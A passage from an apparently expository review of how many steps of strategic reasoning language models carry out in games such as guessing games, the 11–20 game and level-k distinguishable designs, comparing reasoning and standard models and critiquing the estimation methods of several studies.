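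Some of the exceptions occur within a single model family. In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is best whatever the others do. IBM's Granite 4.1 scored 74.3 out of 100 in this game at 3B and 69.4 at 30B, because the small model always bid its true value. In Cournot duopoly, where two firms choose how much to produce, Qwen3.5 improved from 23.2 at 9B to 42.0 at 35B, while Granite fell from 26.0 at 3B to 13.2 at 30B. Mammadli and colleagues found that most Granite models cooperated in this game by holding back output, so their low scores may reflect a tendency to cooperate more than shallow reasoning.

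Leading commercial models show larger differences. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods et al., 2026) ran a tournament over 50 newly generated card games, which no model could have memorised. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro finished 0.63 chips per game above the field's average, and the cheaper Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite finished 0.47 below it. Flash-Lite is presumably the smaller model, though Google doesn't publish the sizes, and the two may differ in other ways. Within months, Google matched 3.1 Pro's score with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a model it sells as lightweight.

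### The shape of the relation

Reasoning depth rises with model size up to about 14B parameters, if we ignore the smallest models' near-zero guesses and very low requests. Over this range, larger models follow the rules more reliably, respond to what they know about the other players, and make choices that fit their own predictions. These improvements are fairly basic, roughly the difference between taking no steps of strategic reasoning and taking one.

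Between 14B and 32B, whether a larger model reasons more steps deep depends on the family. In Qwen 2.5 it does not, and the largest model settles on a guess that a 3B model also reaches. In Qwen3 the largest model reaches about three steps in the 11–20 game, the typical human depth in that game. Above 32B, there is little evidence on depth within a family, and it is old. Gao and colleagues tested eight models in 2024, including Llama 3 at 8B and 70B, and reported that all the advanced models except GPT-3.5 tended to ask for 19 or 20, so there was little sign of more than one step even at 70B. The tournament results make it plausible that still larger models play better, but a model can win more chips by judging probabilities well or making fewer mistakes, without reasoning any further about its opponent.

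This modestly supports the capability view. If size made each step more reliable, and only reliability limited depth, the larger models should have started to string many steps together. The studies contain no credible example of this at these sizes without a trained thinking phase.

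## Do reasoning models go deeper than standard models?

Reasoning models go deeper than standard models in guessing games, usually by one or two steps. Most of the evidence concerns models released between 2023 and mid-2025, and it is weaker for other games. The same reasoning models do little better than standard ones in the 11–20 game. In small games written as payoff tables, the usual estimate of depth often measures something else.

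### Six models in three games

The six models Kader and Lee tested form three pairs, each with a standard model and a later reasoning model from the same company. They estimated each model's average depth (τ) from its 100 sets of answers by maximum likelihood, which finds the value that makes the observed answers most probable.

Their first game was the guessing game, with 11 players and a multiplier of two-thirds as the baseline. The second, which the economists Costa-Gomes and Crawford designed, is less famous and harder to play from memory. Two players each have their own multiplier and range of allowed numbers. A player earns more the closer their guess is to their multiplier times the other player's guess.

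Suppose player 1 can choose from 100 to 900 and has a multiplier of 0.5, while player 2 can choose from 100 to 500 and has a multiplier of 1.5. Level-0 guesses average 500 for player 1 and 300 for player 2. At level 1, player 1 guesses 0.5 × 300 = 150, and player 2 guesses 500 because 1.5 × 500 = 750 is above the limit. At level 2, player 1 guesses 0.5 × 500 = 250. Player 1's guesses at levels 3, 4 and 5 are 112.5, 187.5 and 100, the last of which is player 1's equilibrium guess.

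Because the guesses fall and rise on the way to equilibrium, remembering that good players of guessing games choose low numbers doesn't help much. Kader and Lee used all 16 versions from the original experiment, which take one to eleven steps to reach equilibrium. Their third game was the 11–20 game.

The table shows estimates of τ for two versions of the guessing game and for the other two games. Kader and Lee used data from earlier experiments to calculate the figures for people.

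| Player | Type | Guessing game, ×2/3 | Guessing game, ×1/2 | Asymmetric guessing game | 11–20 game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | standard | 2.39 | 0.56 | failed the pre-test | 0.91 |
| o1-preview | reasoning | 4.42 | 2.52 | 2.84 | 1.21 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | standard | 2.87 | 1.50 | 0.69 | 0.00 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | reasoning | 4.00 | 2.83 | 1.94 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | standard | 0.86 | 0.00 | failed the pre-test | 0.00 |
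| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | reasoning | 2.46 | 2.12 | 1.51 | 1.00 |
| People | | 0.00 | 1.08 | 1.78 | 3.14 |

Kader and Lee ran six versions of the guessing game, varying the multiplier, the number of players and whether the target was based on the average or the median. That gives 18 comparisons between a reasoning model and the same company's standard model. The reasoning model has the higher τ in 15 of them, the two tie in two, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores higher than its successor in one. Both kinds of model do worse when the multiplier changes from two-thirds to one-half, but GPT-4 loses three-quarters of its depth and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking less than a sixth. One would expect this if the standard models had relied more on knowing the famous two-thirds version.

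The study's highest estimate is 7.09, for o1 in the two-player version, but it is the least informative about depth because one step of reasoning is enough to solve that version.

The estimates for people in the guessing game are hard to believe. A τ of 0 means that nobody reasons about the others, yet the players in Nagel's data guessed 36.7 on average, and the level-k fit to human data gives a mixture of levels 0, 1 and 2. The estimate of 4.00 for Claude 4 Sonnet has a 95% confidence interval from 0.00 to 4.23, so this procedure can evidently produce very different values from nearly the same data.

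Kader and Lee also compared the raw guesses, which doesn't require a model of how players reason. Excluding the version in which guesses should rise, the reasoning models guessed clearly lower than people in 8 of 15 comparisons and never clearly higher. The standard models guessed clearly lower than people in one comparison and clearly higher in five.

The asymmetric guessing game gives the best evidence of a real gain in depth. Before the game, the researchers told each model what the other player would choose and asked for the best reply. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash got this wrong almost every time, so they could not reliably take even one step of reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed but then mostly played at level 0 or 1. All three reasoning models reasoned more deeply than that, and o1 chose the equilibrium more often than people did in 12 of the 16 versions.

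The 11–20 game does not show the same gain, even though a general improvement in strategic depth should appear in this simpler game too. Only the two Gemini models differ by a full step, and people went much deeper than any model. Part of this shortfall may come from the estimation method. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's requests fell into separate clusters, which a Poisson distribution fits badly, and the level-k estimate rates the model as high as people or higher. The method also treats every request below 16 as random, although the equilibrium mix includes 15 a quarter of the time. But these problems are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet so often asked for 20 or chose at random.

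None of the pairs isolates the effect of reasoning training. GPT-4 is about a year and a half older than o1-preview, and even the two Claude models are seven months apart. Comparing Claude 4 Sonnet with its thinking on and off would have been much cleaner, but Kader and Lee did not test it with thinking off.

### Estimating depth from 30 choices

Jia and colleagues covered more models and more kinds of game. They had 22 models play 13 small games 30 times each, and estimated τ for each model in each game. They presented each game as a table of payoffs and asked the model to answer with its chosen row or column, without any thinking. Standard models therefore had to answer at once, while reasoning models could still think first, which makes the contrast between the two types as large as possible.

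Their model combines the cognitive hierarchy with noisy choice. The predicted probability of action a is

P(a) = Σ f(k) × e^(γkU(a)) / Σ e^(γkU(b))

where the first sum runs over levels k and the second over all available actions b. As before, f(k) is the Poisson share of players at level k, and U is the expected payoff given what a level-k player believes about the lower levels. The new parameter, γ, is the precision of choice. Level-0 players choose at random, and the model assumes that players choose more precisely the deeper they reason. A computer then searches for the pair of values τ and γ that makes the 30 observed choices most probable.

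The prisoner's dilemma shows what this does in practice. Two players who cooperate get 3 each, two who defect get 1 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, which makes it a dominant strategy. If γ is large, everyone from level 1 upwards defects, and level-0 players defect half the time. The predicted share of defections is then

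1 − e^(−τ) / 2

A model that defects in 27 of 30 trials gets τ = ln 5 ≈ 1.61, and one that defects in 29 gets τ = ln 15 ≈ 2.71. The two extra defections raise the estimate by about one step, although recognizing that defecting is best takes only one step of reasoning. With 30 defections, no finite τ fits best because a higher τ always fits slightly better, so the result depends on where the search stops.

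The same 27 defections also fit a τ of 3 if γ is about 0.8. Deeper players who choose less precisely can defect as often as shallower players who choose very precisely, so the share of defections alone can't determine both τ and γ. In games like this, τ mostly reflects how consistently a model takes a single step of reasoning. Granite 3.1 3B, a small standard model from IBM, has the highest τ estimate in the baseline prisoner's dilemma, at 3.895.

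### DeepSeek and Llama

Jia and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 lead in depth of strategic reasoning. Counting ties, these models ranked first in six, seven and five games respectively. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 are the closest to a matched pair in their data. They are the same size because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model further, mainly with reinforcement learning. Comparing the 405-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 can show the effect of size alone.

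| Game | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive, baseline | 0.142 | 0.075 | 0.988 | 1.298 |
| Competitive, high stakes | 0.390 | 1.198 | 0.910 | 0.964 |
| Competitive, low stakes | 0.042 | 0.233 | 0.177 | 1.548 |
| Cooperation, baseline | 0.183 | 3.550 | 0.379 | 1.066 |
| Cooperation, high payoff | 0.003 | 4.226 | 0.001 | 0.717 |
| Cooperation, unequal payoffs | 1.118 | 3.944 | 1.118 | 0.000 |
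| Prisoner's dilemma, baseline | 1.399 | 2.718 | 1.368 | 1.431 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, high punishment | 0.173 | 1.322 | 0.290 | 0.173 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, low punishment | 1.346 | 2.929 | 1.180 | 1.475 |
| Sequential | 0.883 | 0.516 | 0.688 | 0.357 |
| Uncertain payoffs, 50–50 | 1.295 | 4.225 | 1.658 | 0.340 |
| Uncertain payoffs, 90–10 | 1.347 | 4.225 | 0.226 | 0.069 |
| Signalling | 3.410 | 3.079 | 1.543 | 2.336 |

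R1 scores higher than V3 in 10 of the 13 games. The exceptions are the baseline competitive game, the sequential game and the signalling game, in which one player knows the true payoffs and the other sees a false table. The larger Llama is fifty times the size of the smaller one but scores higher in only five games. At face value, reasoning training adds a good deal of depth, while this increase in size adds none.

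The published measures of fit undermine both comparisons. For Llama 8B, the fitted model explains the choices no better than random choice does in nine of the 13 games, and in eight of those nine the estimate of γ is 0. At γ = 0, players at every level choose at random, so any value of τ fits equally well and the reported value is meaningless. Llama 8B's higher τ in all three competitive games is meaningless for this reason. The larger model's choices in those games follow the payoffs somewhat, so if anything it played better. This comparison is therefore not evidence that size makes no difference.

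The labels for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 seem to be swapped in either the main table or the appendix. The main table gives R1 and o3-mini identical estimates in all three cooperation games, so their measures of fit should match too. In the appendix, however, V3's measures match o3-mini's and R1's do not. R1 leads in ten games if the appendix is wrong, but V3 does if the main table is wrong. The accompanying text treats R1 as the stronger model, but it could be based on a mislabelled table.

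DeepSeek also trained several smaller models on reasoning text from R1. One of these was built from Llama 3.1 8B, so the two can be compared as a second pair of equal size. The reasoning-trained version has a higher τ than the original in four games and a lower one in seven. This comparison can't settle the question either, because most of the original model's estimates are meaningless.

### What a high estimate can mean

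The value 4.225 appears nine times across five models in the two games with uncertain payoffs. It is probably where the computer's search stops in these two games, not a limit of the whole method, since o1 reaches 4.741 in another game. For o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Claude 3 Opus in the 90–10 version, γ is 0 and the fit is no better than chance, so these three get the top score even though their choices are random under the fitted model.

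These two games couldn't reveal much depth of reasoning. A player doesn't know which of two payoff tables applies, but the first row pays more in both tables, whatever the opponent does. A player who notices this can choose the first row without predicting the opponent's move or estimating which table is more likely.

Some of the printed numbers are also inconsistent with each other. In the baseline prisoner's dilemma, o1 has a τ of 0.143 and o3-mini has a τ of 3.352, but both have the same nearly perfect fit of −0.023. That fit means the fitted model gave the observed choices a probability of about 98%. With a τ of 0.143, 87% of players would be at level 0, choosing at random, so no action could have a probability above 57%. If the method works as described, o1's estimated depth and its fit can't both be right. The depth estimate is probably the wrong one, and it is the only reason o1 looks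 shallow here.

A game with two equilibria causes a different problem, because a high τ can identify cautious players who don't necessarily reason deeply. In the baseline cooperation game, cooperating yields 8 or 0 and the safe action yields 7 or 5. Against a level-0 opponent, who picks at random, cooperating averages 4 and the safe action averages 6, so a level-1 player plays safe, and so does every level above. A model that correctly expects its opponent to cooperate, and always cooperates itself, reaches the better equilibrium, but the estimation can only classify its choices as random.

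These weaknesses are partly unavoidable in small games. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts 144 games with two actions per player by the number of reasoning steps they require. In 36, both players have a dominant action, so one step reaches the equilibrium. In another 18, the best replies form a cycle, so a player who keeps reasoning returns to a choice already considered. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* responds to the reliance on familiar games, including in Jia and colleagues' work, by constructing games in which different levels of reasoning lead to different choices.

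The result of Jia and colleagues' comparison with people depends just as much on the details. They used a single three-by-three game from a 1994 experiment and report that six models reasoned more deeply than the human players. In an earlier version of the paper, they counted 17 because they included models with step-by-step prompts and the models trained on R1's text.

### Standard models in 15 games

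*CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested only standard models, so its results are a baseline for the reasoning models rather than a comparison. It used four classic games and eleven randomly generated ones, each played for 30 rounds, and fitted both a level-k and a cognitive hierarchy model. When the language models had no record of earlier rounds, their mean level was between 0.66 and 1.13 in the level-k model and between 0.44 and 1.25 in the cognitive hierarchy model.

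| Standard model | Mean level, level-k | Mean level, cognitive hierarchy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.05 | 1.22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.13 | 0.75 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-max | 0.68 | 0.44 |

A mean of about one step agrees with most of Kader and Lee's results for standard models outside the two-thirds game. It also suggests that the higher estimates for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in that game are partly due to the game's fame. The model included no level above 3, but Liu and colleagues found that adding a level 4 hardly improved the fit, perhaps because levels 3 and 4 predict nearly the same choices in games this small.

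Showing the models what had happened in earlier rounds raised the mean level for all six. Letting each model discuss the game with another copy of itself before choosing lowered it for five of the six, with GPT-4o dropping from 1.10 to 0.60. More text about a game evidently does not by itself deepen a standard model's play. The same may or may not be true of a reasoning model's own thinking. Jia and colleagues found that longer chains of thought did not reliably help, but that is only a first indication that it is.

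### Newer models

All these estimates describe models that their developers have since replaced. Most leading models are now reasoning models, so recent benchmarks mostly compare reasoning models with each other and include one or two older standard models for reference. The benchmarks also tend to measure solutions or winnings, which are only indirectly related to the number of steps of strategic reasoning.

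*GT-HarmBench* (2026) uses games to study AI safety risks, and also tests whether models can find a game's Nash equilibrium. GPT-4o scored 0.53 on this test, compared with 0.84 for GPT-5.1 and 0.87 for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The improvement is large, but the newer models came out more than a year after GPT-4o and differ from it in more than reasoning. GPT-5 Mini scored 0.72, which suggests that size still matters among newer models, though OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its GPT-5 models.

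Shadarevian and colleagues ran a tournament of newly generated card games among 12 models, so recall is less likely to explain the results. Llama 3.3 70B, a standard model from 2024, finished last, at 2.56 chips per game below the field's average, while the next-weakest model was only 0.55 below. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished first, at 0.72 above average, but its confidence interval overlaps those of several rivals. On 27 games for which the researchers could calculate an exact equilibrium, the leading models won as much as an equilibrium player would, and the weaker ones lost to equilibrium play.

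The gap between strong and weak models widened from 3.3 chips per game overall to 5.6 on the eight most complex games. It grew most in games where the best action depends on how the rest of the hand unfolds. It did not grow in the same way in games where the best action depends heavily on the opponent, and Shadarevian and colleagues conclude that reasoning about the opponent does not yet improve results when models play a single hand. The best current models' lead may therefore come largely from planning ahead and handling uncertainty, and little from extra steps of reasoning about what the opponent expects them to do.

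Results from other suites call for more caution. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes five games meant to test strategic depth, but its 11–20 game differs from Arad and Rubinstein's. Its rules give both players their requests if the two add up to 20 or less, which can't happen because the lowest allowed request is 11. The lower request therefore always wins, so the equilibrium is 11, but the paper gives 15. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that its own first release had a wrong equilibrium target and recorded default values as if models had chosen them.

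The explanations that newer models write give some direct evidence that they reason through several steps. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) had models play a game with no pure-strategy equilibrium, in which one row offers the row player a large prize. The study classified two replies in which Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the other row. In both, the model predicted that its opponent would expect it to go for the prize, and it chose the best response to that. This is at least two steps beyond going for the prize. However, one of the two replies named the 2001 paper by Goeree and Holt, which studied how people play such games.

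Claude Haiku 5.5 solved for the equilibrium directly, and in 17 of 20 sampled replies as the column player it correctly stated the probabilities with which it should mix its two actions. In ten of the 20 replies it then chose an action because it increased the two players' joint earnings, and in the other ten because it had the larger equilibrium probability. An estimate of depth based only on these choices would not reflect the equilibrium calculation.

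## How many steps can current models carry out?

Most of the estimates in the previous section were between zero and four steps, but they measure how many steps models took, which may be fewer than they can carry out. To find the limit, an experimenter has to give a model a reason to take many steps and be able to tell from its answer how many it took.

### Games that give each depth its own choice

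Most games fail the second requirement because players of different depths make the same choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, everyone who reasons at all defects. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, by Zhang and Sarkar (August 2026), gives a less obvious example. It is a simplified version of a negotiation game that Zhang and colleagues had used to study depth. Two players each claim part of a pool of items, and they receive their claims only if the pool can cover both. The best response to any claim is to ask for everything left.

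Suppose the pool is ten coins and a level-0 player claims seven. A level-1 player then claims three, and a level-2 player, expecting a claim of three, claims seven. Levels 4, 6 and 8 claim seven as well. Nobody can tell from a claim of seven whether the player has reasoned eight steps deep or not at all, and repeating the experiment doesn't help. (In the original game the players take turns making offers and don't know each other's valuations, so the overlap may be less complete.)

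Zhang and Sarkar therefore require that a game be level-k distinguishable. Let a(0) be the level-0 anchor and a(k) the best response to a(k−1). A game is distinguishable up to depth K if a(0), a(1), …, a(K) are all different. Any game with a finite number of choices has a largest such K, because the sequence must eventually repeat a choice. The original 11–20 game is distinguishable up to depth 9. In the two-thirds guessing game, a player who rounds to whole numbers guesses 1 at both level 9 and level 10.

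This condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a model can also get the right number by luck, from memory, or by spotting a pattern in the sequence.

### The Ring 11–20 game

Zhang and Sarkar designed a new game in which patterns help less. Five players sit in a ring, and each chooses a whole number from 1 to 20. Players receive the number they choose, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 less than their left neighbour's number, and plus 3 if it is exactly 7 more than their right neighbour's.

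A player who ignores the neighbours picks 20. A level-k player assumes that both neighbours are level k−1 and has three options worth comparing.

| Both neighbours choose | 3 less earns | 7 more earns | 20 earns | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 27 | not allowed | 20 | 17 |
| 17 | 24 | not allowed | 20 | 14 |
| 14 | 21 | not allowed | 20 | 11 |
| 11 | 18 | 21 | 20 | 18 |

The best response is to subtract 3 if the neighbours choose 14 or more, and to add 7 if they choose 11, 12 or 13. Starting from 20, this gives

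20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13

for levels 0 to 9. The best response to 13 is 20, so level 10 looks the same as level 0. A model that sees the first few numbers fall by 3 and simply keeps subtracting will answer 8 at level 4 instead of 18, and its answer will match no level.

The other three games in the study are adaptations of known ones.

| Game | Rules | Choices from level 0 upwards |
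|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | Choose 50 to 70 and receive it, plus 24 if it is exactly 2 below the opponent's number, or 8 if exactly 1 below | 70, 68, 66, … 50 |
| All-pay auction | Bid 0 to 10. Both players pay their bids, and the higher bid wins 12 (a tie gives 6 each) | 0, 1, 2, … 10 |
| Nash demand | Demand 1 to 20 from a prize of 20. If the demands exceed 20, the lower one gets 80% of its demand and the other gets nothing | 20, 19, 18, … 11, 9 |

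These sequences move in equal steps, so a model can work out the first best response and then extend the pattern without reasoning further about the players. The only exception is the last step in Nash demand, where extending the pattern gives 10 but the correct answer is 9.

### Stating the opponent's level

Zhang and Sarkar tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. In each game, every model faced opponents of levels 0 to 9, so the correct answers were one to ten steps deep. The researchers ran each combination 20 times. For opponents up to level 3, the prompt described the opponent's thinking in words. For higher levels, it named the level and explained that a player at each level best-responds to the level below.

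The table shows how often each model chose exactly the right number, with the share of answers within one step of the right depth in brackets. The Ring figures leave out depth 10.

| Game | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.6 27B | Gemma 4 31B | DeepSeek v4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49.0% (99.0%) | 91.0% (95.5%) | 88.5% (96.5%) | 89.5% (99.5%) |
| All-pay auction | 54.0% (100%) | 92.5% (100%) | 87.5% (95.5%) | 91.0% (100%) |
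| Nash demand | 49.0% (91.0%) | 83.5% (94.0%) | 88.0% (89.5%) | 86.5% (89.0%) |
| Ring 11–20 | 41.1% (97.8%) | 86.0% (98.3%) | 71.1% (80.6%) | 86.7% (89.4%) |

The Ring results for Qwen and DeepSeek are the best evidence that current models can carry out long chains of strategic reasoning. Both models were exactly right about 86% of the time over depths 1 to 9, in a game they could not have seen before and with a pattern they could not easily extend. Earlier ring experiments with people tested for no more than about four steps, because that is the most that people usually carry out.

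The Nash demand results are less convincing. A demand of 10 matches no level, so a model that extended the pattern would fail every trial at depth 10 and could score at most 90% overall. Gemma and DeepSeek came within one step 89–90% of the time, which suggests that they may have extended the pattern.

An earlier section described the depth a player shows as min(c, b + 1), where c is the number of steps the player can carry out and b is the depth it expects of its opponents. Stating the opponent's level in the prompt fixes b, and some current models can then carry out at least nine steps. This makes it more plausible that models often show one or two steps because they expect their opponents to reason shallowly. However, these models are newer than most of those in the previous section, and from level 4 upwards the prompt set out the whole procedure, which a model negotiating a contract would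 have to think of itself.

The figures are also less precise than 200 trials per cell would suggest. Repeated trials used identical prompts and little randomness, so they often produced much the same answer. When Zhang and Sarkar allowed for this, the confidence intervals for each model's overall accuracy became about four times as wide.

### Do errors compound?

If small errors at each step compound, as the capability view suggests, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete ten steps correctly about 60% of the time (0.95^10). To complete ten steps correctly 90% of the time, it needs to get each step right about 99% of the time.

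*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) uses this argument to explain why models fail at tasks that are tedious but not difficult, such as counting many different words in a paragraph. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) stress that, by the same formula, a small improvement in accuracy per step produces a large gain.

The formula's assumptions, that errors are independent and all steps equally reliable, often fail. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, gave three reasoning models eight kinds of repetitive task, such as reversing a list, and found that a constant, independent error rate fitted the results poorly. They attribute this to correlation between errors within an answer. If errors were perfectly correlated, so that a model got either every step right or every step wrong, 95% accuracy per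 step would mean 95% success over ten steps, instead of the 60% expected with independent errors. Success can also be lower than the formula predicts. Sinha and colleagues found that models answering without thinking made more mistakes once their earlier mistakes were in the conversation, so their accuracy per step fell as the task went on.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 49% over depths 1 to 10, but its mistakes did not follow the pattern expected from compounding errors. It carried out the required number of steps up to depth 4 and was consistently one step short at greater depths. A model that was always right up to depth 4 and always one step short afterwards would score 40% in most of the games and 44% in Ring, which is close to Sonnet's actual results. Under the formula, a 49% average corresponds to an accuracy of about 87% per step, but compounding errors would have made Sonnet's accuracy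 decline gradually from the first step and scattered its wrong answers.

Sonnet's written reasoning also supports this conclusion. Zhang and Sarkar had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, extract the series of choices that each model wrote down before its answer, such as 70, 68, 66. They then checked whether each number was a best response to the one before. Sonnet's individual steps were generally correct, but it took too few of them. A miscount of this kind leaves the answer one step short whether the chain has five steps or ten.

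The most likely explanation is that Sonnet confused the labels, perhaps by taking the opponent's level in the prompt as its own. Against a level-5 opponent in the modified 11–20 game, Sonnet should expect 60 and answer 58. If it falls one step short, it expects 62 and answers 60, as a level-5 player would. The shortfall also begins where the prompt switches from describing opponents in words to naming their levels, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of this change from the effect of greater depth.

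Sonnet may also have reasoned less than some of the other models. Zhang and Sarkar requested the default reasoning effort for Gemma and Qwen, but sent no reasoning setting for Sonnet or DeepSeek, so those two ran at the provider's default.

Ten steps is few compared with what models can do on other tasks. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, and asked for the total of a long series of these words. Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model in the same line, could add up 432 numbers in one answer with at least 80% accuracy, and GPT-5 could add up 2,176. If errors were independent, that would mean roughly one error per 1,900 steps for Sonnet 4 and one per 9,800 for GPT-5. Working out a best response is harder than adding a number, and a chain of best responses can't be split into parts as a sum can. Even so, it would be surprising if a model of this kind could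 carry out no more than ten best responses.

Zhang and Sarkar's experiment cannot show whether size or thinking time produces these long chains, because it includes one model from each of four developers, each at a single reasoning setting. Sinha and colleagues varied both, but in a task with no opponent. Without thinking, the larger models in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families kept a running total correctly for more turns than the smaller ones. When models had to add up a whole series in one answer, DeepSeek-V3 could add only a few numbers without writing out its reasoning, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could add over 100.

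### Inferring the opponent's level from past moves

Players are rarely told how deeply their opponents reason. In a second set of trials, Zhang and Sarkar removed the description and let the models look up 30 of the opponent's past moves. A program generated these moves using the noisy logit rule from the first section, with payoffs rescaled from 0 to 1 and a precision λ of 1, 3 or 10. The models did badly at λ = 1 and λ = 3, and at λ = 10 their accuracy depended almost entirely on the game.

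The study counts an answer as correct if it is the best response to an opponent who makes no errors, but the opponents in the histories do make errors. The difference in accuracy between the games may therefore not mean that the models could infer depth in one and not in the other. The table shows which answer has the highest payoff against a level-1 opponent at λ = 10, calculated from the study's payoffs and noise rule. The last column gives the models' accuracy over all target depths.

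| Game | Opponent's commonest move | Answer scored as correct | Best-paying answer | Models exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 68 (96% of moves) | 66, earning 89.0 | 66 | 80.5–90.5% |
| Ring 11–20 | 17 (84%) | 14, earning 22.4 | 14 | 55.0–65.6% |
| All-pay auction | 1 (67%) | 2, earning 7.4 | 3, earning 8.1 | 10.0–18.0% |
| Nash demand | 19 (41%) | 18, earning 5.9 | 15, earning 10.5 | 0.5–2.5% |

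The models are more accurate when the opponent is more consistent. In Nash demand, a player who demands 18 gets nothing whenever the opponent demands 18 or a little less, which happens more than half the time, so demanding several steps less earns more. A model that took the noise in the opponent's demands into account would therefore almost never give the answer scored as correct. In the auction, the most profitable bid is one above the scored bid at every target depth from 2 to 9, and the models were within one step of the scored bid 78–90% of the time. In Ring, the scored answer is also not the most profitable one at some depths. Against level-2 neighbours, for example, the scored answer of 11 earns about 17.7, while choosing 20 earns 20.

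A mismatch between the move histories and the scoring explains two of the errors that Zhang and Sarkar single out. Against a non-strategic opponent, the models went several steps past the depth of 1 scored as correct, even though their reasoning described the opponent correctly. These opponents' past moves were completely random, but the scoring assumed that a level-0 player always chooses the anchor. Against random bids in the auction, the best bid is 10, which the study counts as nine steps too deep. Against random demands in the Nash demand game, the best answer is also 10, which earns 9.0 on average, compared with 1.7 for 19, the answer scored as correct.

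The other error occurred at depth 10 in the modified 11–20 game. The models identified the opponent's usual choice, 52, almost perfectly, but in 64 of 80 trials they returned to the default of 70 instead of undercutting to 50. Undercutting earns 50, plus a bonus of 24 if the opponent chooses 52, so it beats a certain 70 only if the opponent chooses 52 more than about 83% of the time. Under the noise rule, the opponent does so about 76% of the time, so the models were right to choose 70 over 50.

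High accuracy in this condition isn't evidence of deep reasoning either, because a model that sees an opponent repeatedly choose 60 can answer 58 after a single step, without knowing that 60 is level-5 play. This probably explains why Sonnet was exactly right more often when it had to study the history than when the prompt stated the level (81% against 49% in the modified 11–20 game, and 61% against 41% in Ring).

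Zhang and Sarkar also found that models gave the scored answer more often when they wrote that the opponent was reasoning about them. DeepSeek's accuracy was 21% with such a statement and 10% without. They conclude that this kind of reasoning substantially improves performance. However, the comparison mixes games and noise levels, and such statements may be more common in trials where the pattern is easy to see. Sonnet wrote them in only 6% of trials, the lowest share of the four models, yet its overall accuracy works out slightly higher than the others'.

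### Direct tests of inference

Two other recent studies used repeated games against computer opponents of known depth. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) used a hide-and-seek game with two actions and scored each decision against the opponent's actual probabilities, so noise could not distort the scores. When the researchers told the model what the opponent expected GPT-5.4 to do next, it chose the better action in 96.3% of 54 decisions. When it relied on its own estimates of the opponent's belief, it did so in 66.7%. In a separate test, its estimates were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%. GPT-5.4 could nearly always reproduce the opponent's calculations when given the opponent's exact rules, so its difficulty in this game was working out what the opponent believed.

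Xie and colleagues also found that larger models did not consistently do better. Against an opponent that models how other players learn, the 3B version of Qwen 2.5 lost an average of 4.9 points per match as the seeker, while the 72B version lost 13.0.

Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, reached a more favourable conclusion about GPT-5. It played a disguised version of rock-paper-scissors for 40 rounds against programs of level 0, 1 or 2, with no information about them except the results. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three, and its scores rose with the program's level, while people's fell slightly. When the researchers modelled its choices, they usually placed GPT-5 one level above its opponent, the correct depth. They left out the 45% of all trials in which they could not identify a clear belief about the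 opponent's level.

The studies used different models and different measures. Sohail and colleagues inferred GPT-5's beliefs from its choices, but Xie and colleagues point out that a player can choose correctly despite having inaccurate beliefs. In a two-action game, for example, a player who thinks the opponent will choose left with probability 55% acts the same way as one who correctly puts it at 95%. GPT-5's opponents also reasoned at most two steps. Its success shows that it can recognise when to use one, two or three steps, but the study did not test whether it could recognise an opponent who reasons eight steps.

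## Looking ahead in sequential games

In most of the games discussed so far, players choose at the same time, so each has to guess what the other is doing. When players take turns, they can also think ahead about how the other will respond to a move and what they will do then. A model that can reason nine steps deep about an opponent who chooses at the same time might or might not be able to look nine moves ahead.

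### Solving a game from its last move

The centipede game is the standard illustration of backward induction, which means solving a game from its last move to its first. Two players take turns, and on each turn the player can stop the game or pass. Each pass doubles the total payoff, and a player who stops takes four-fifths of it. The table shows what each player receives, in dollars, in a six-move version.

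| Game stops at | Who moves | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | Player 1 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Move 2 | Player 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Move 3 | Player 1 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| Move 4 | Player 2 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| Move 5 | Player 1 | 6.40 | 1.60 |
| Move 6 | Player 2 | 3.20 | 12.80 |
| Nobody stops | | 25.60 | 6.40 |

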